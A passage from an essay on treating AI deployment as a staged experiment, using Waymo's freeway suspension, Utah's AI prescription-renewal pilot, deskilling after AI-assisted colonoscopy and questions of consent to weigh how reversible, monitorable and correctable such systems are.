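Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a much longer record. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports two recalls by the end of the month, one of which did not yet have a fix.

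Waymo also found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is consistent with the suspension, because a fault that is well worth fixing can have little effect on the average. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. If a new fault on freeways caused ten more, the cars would still have 81% fewer crashes than human drivers.

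The distance, 270 million miles, is also short for comparing deaths. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so ordinary driving over that distance would lead to only three or four deaths.

In some ways the suspension is a model of correction. California acted on near misses, before anybody got hurt. It restricted the cars only where they had failed, and it didn't need Waymo's agreement. A restriction is the obvious response to a fault that nobody can repair yet. But if the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, some passengers who switch to human drivers will be hurt in crashes that Waymo's cars would have avoided. The second pause in a year suggests that either the earlier correction was incomplete or the cars had run into a new problem.

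Even a careful company can think it has corrected a fault when it hasn't. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars kept driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, but the district found more violations afterwards through the cameras on its buses, and in December the company announced a recall.

### Harm that is too fast or too slow to correct

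The most obvious objection is that some harm can't be undone. Restoring a robot pet to last week's version doesn't heal the child it harmed. Van de Poel accepts this and asks only that people be able to reverse the system's own evolution. He considers it unrealistic to demand that all its consequences be reversible.

A small first stage can limit the deaths from a fatal fault, but it may not prevent the first one. Suppose a fault in a self-driving car causes one death per million miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A fleet of 10,000 cars will kill someone about once a day, whereas a fleet of ten will take nearly three years on average to cause a death. If the company learns of the fault only from the first death, someone dies in both cases. But if it then needs a week to find the cause and stop the cars, the large fleet will kill about seven more people in that time, and the small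 one almost certainly nobody.

Experiments are therefore a poor way to learn about catastrophes. The best reply is to exclude some uses from the experiment, as Utah does with drugs that could do severe harm, and study those uses through simulations and near misses. Some releases are also irreversible. For example, once a company lets anyone download a model, it can't take back the copies, so it has to do its staged testing before release.

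Other harm develops too slowly for the monitors to catch. Utah's medical board warned that patients who keep renewing a prescription without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal might look reasonable. Nolla's app can prescribe clindamycin, a skin antibiotic, and wide use of such antibiotics can make bacteria resistant to them. A physician reviewing one patient's prescription wouldn't see that happening. A one-year pilot can't detect harm that takes two years to appear, and Utah's pilots last only three years even with both extensions.

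Researchers can keep following patients after a pilot ends and compare them with similar patients who saw a doctor. This comparison requires leaving some places or groups without the system for long enough, which companies and patients may resist if the system seems to be working. If everybody had started using satellite navigation in the same month, researchers would have had a much harder time telling how it affected people's sense of direction.

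### Dependence

By the time a slow harm becomes visible, people may no longer be able to do without the system. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet which changes it needs. Once people know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Utah's plan to return to full review after a serious incident depends on enough physicians being available. If the app were issuing 10,000 prescriptions a week and each review took five minutes, the company would immediately need about 21 full-time physicians, or 42 if two had to approve each prescription. Without them, patients would have to wait, and the state might hesitate to order full review.

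The physicians may also be out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the decline. Still, it is a reason to doubt that people who take over from a system will always do the work as well as they did before it was introduced.

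Van de Poel would design systems that leave room for people to intervene, even if that allows some misuse. Organisations can also practise working without the system, as pilots practise flying by hand, and keep enough staff to do so. This uses up some of the savings that made automation attractive, but an organisation that won't pay for it can't count on being able to switch the system off.

### Consent

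Patients who sign up for Nolla's app choose to take part, although they may not realise how little anyone knows about its rare mistakes. Medical researchers normally need each participant's informed consent, but pedestrians who share a road with test cars never chose to take part, and nobody could collect consent from everyone who might cross a road. Experiments with AI can also involve legal exceptions that the people affected never hear about. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract.

 

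One reply is that a community can consent collectively. In a 2016 article on experimental technology, van de Poel lists conditions for a responsible experiment, which include informing the people involved, letting them withdraw, giving vulnerable people extra protection and getting approval from a democratically legitimate body. A city council could meet the last condition by holding a public hearing before it allowed test cars. People also never consented individually to sharing the roads with human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Refusing every experiment would leave people exposed to that danger.

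Collective consent can be weak, though. A majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on other people, such as those who walk because they can't afford a car. Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to self-driving tests by executive order in 2015, and publicly welcomed Uber's cars the following year after the company had trouble with California regulators. He suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash in Tempe.
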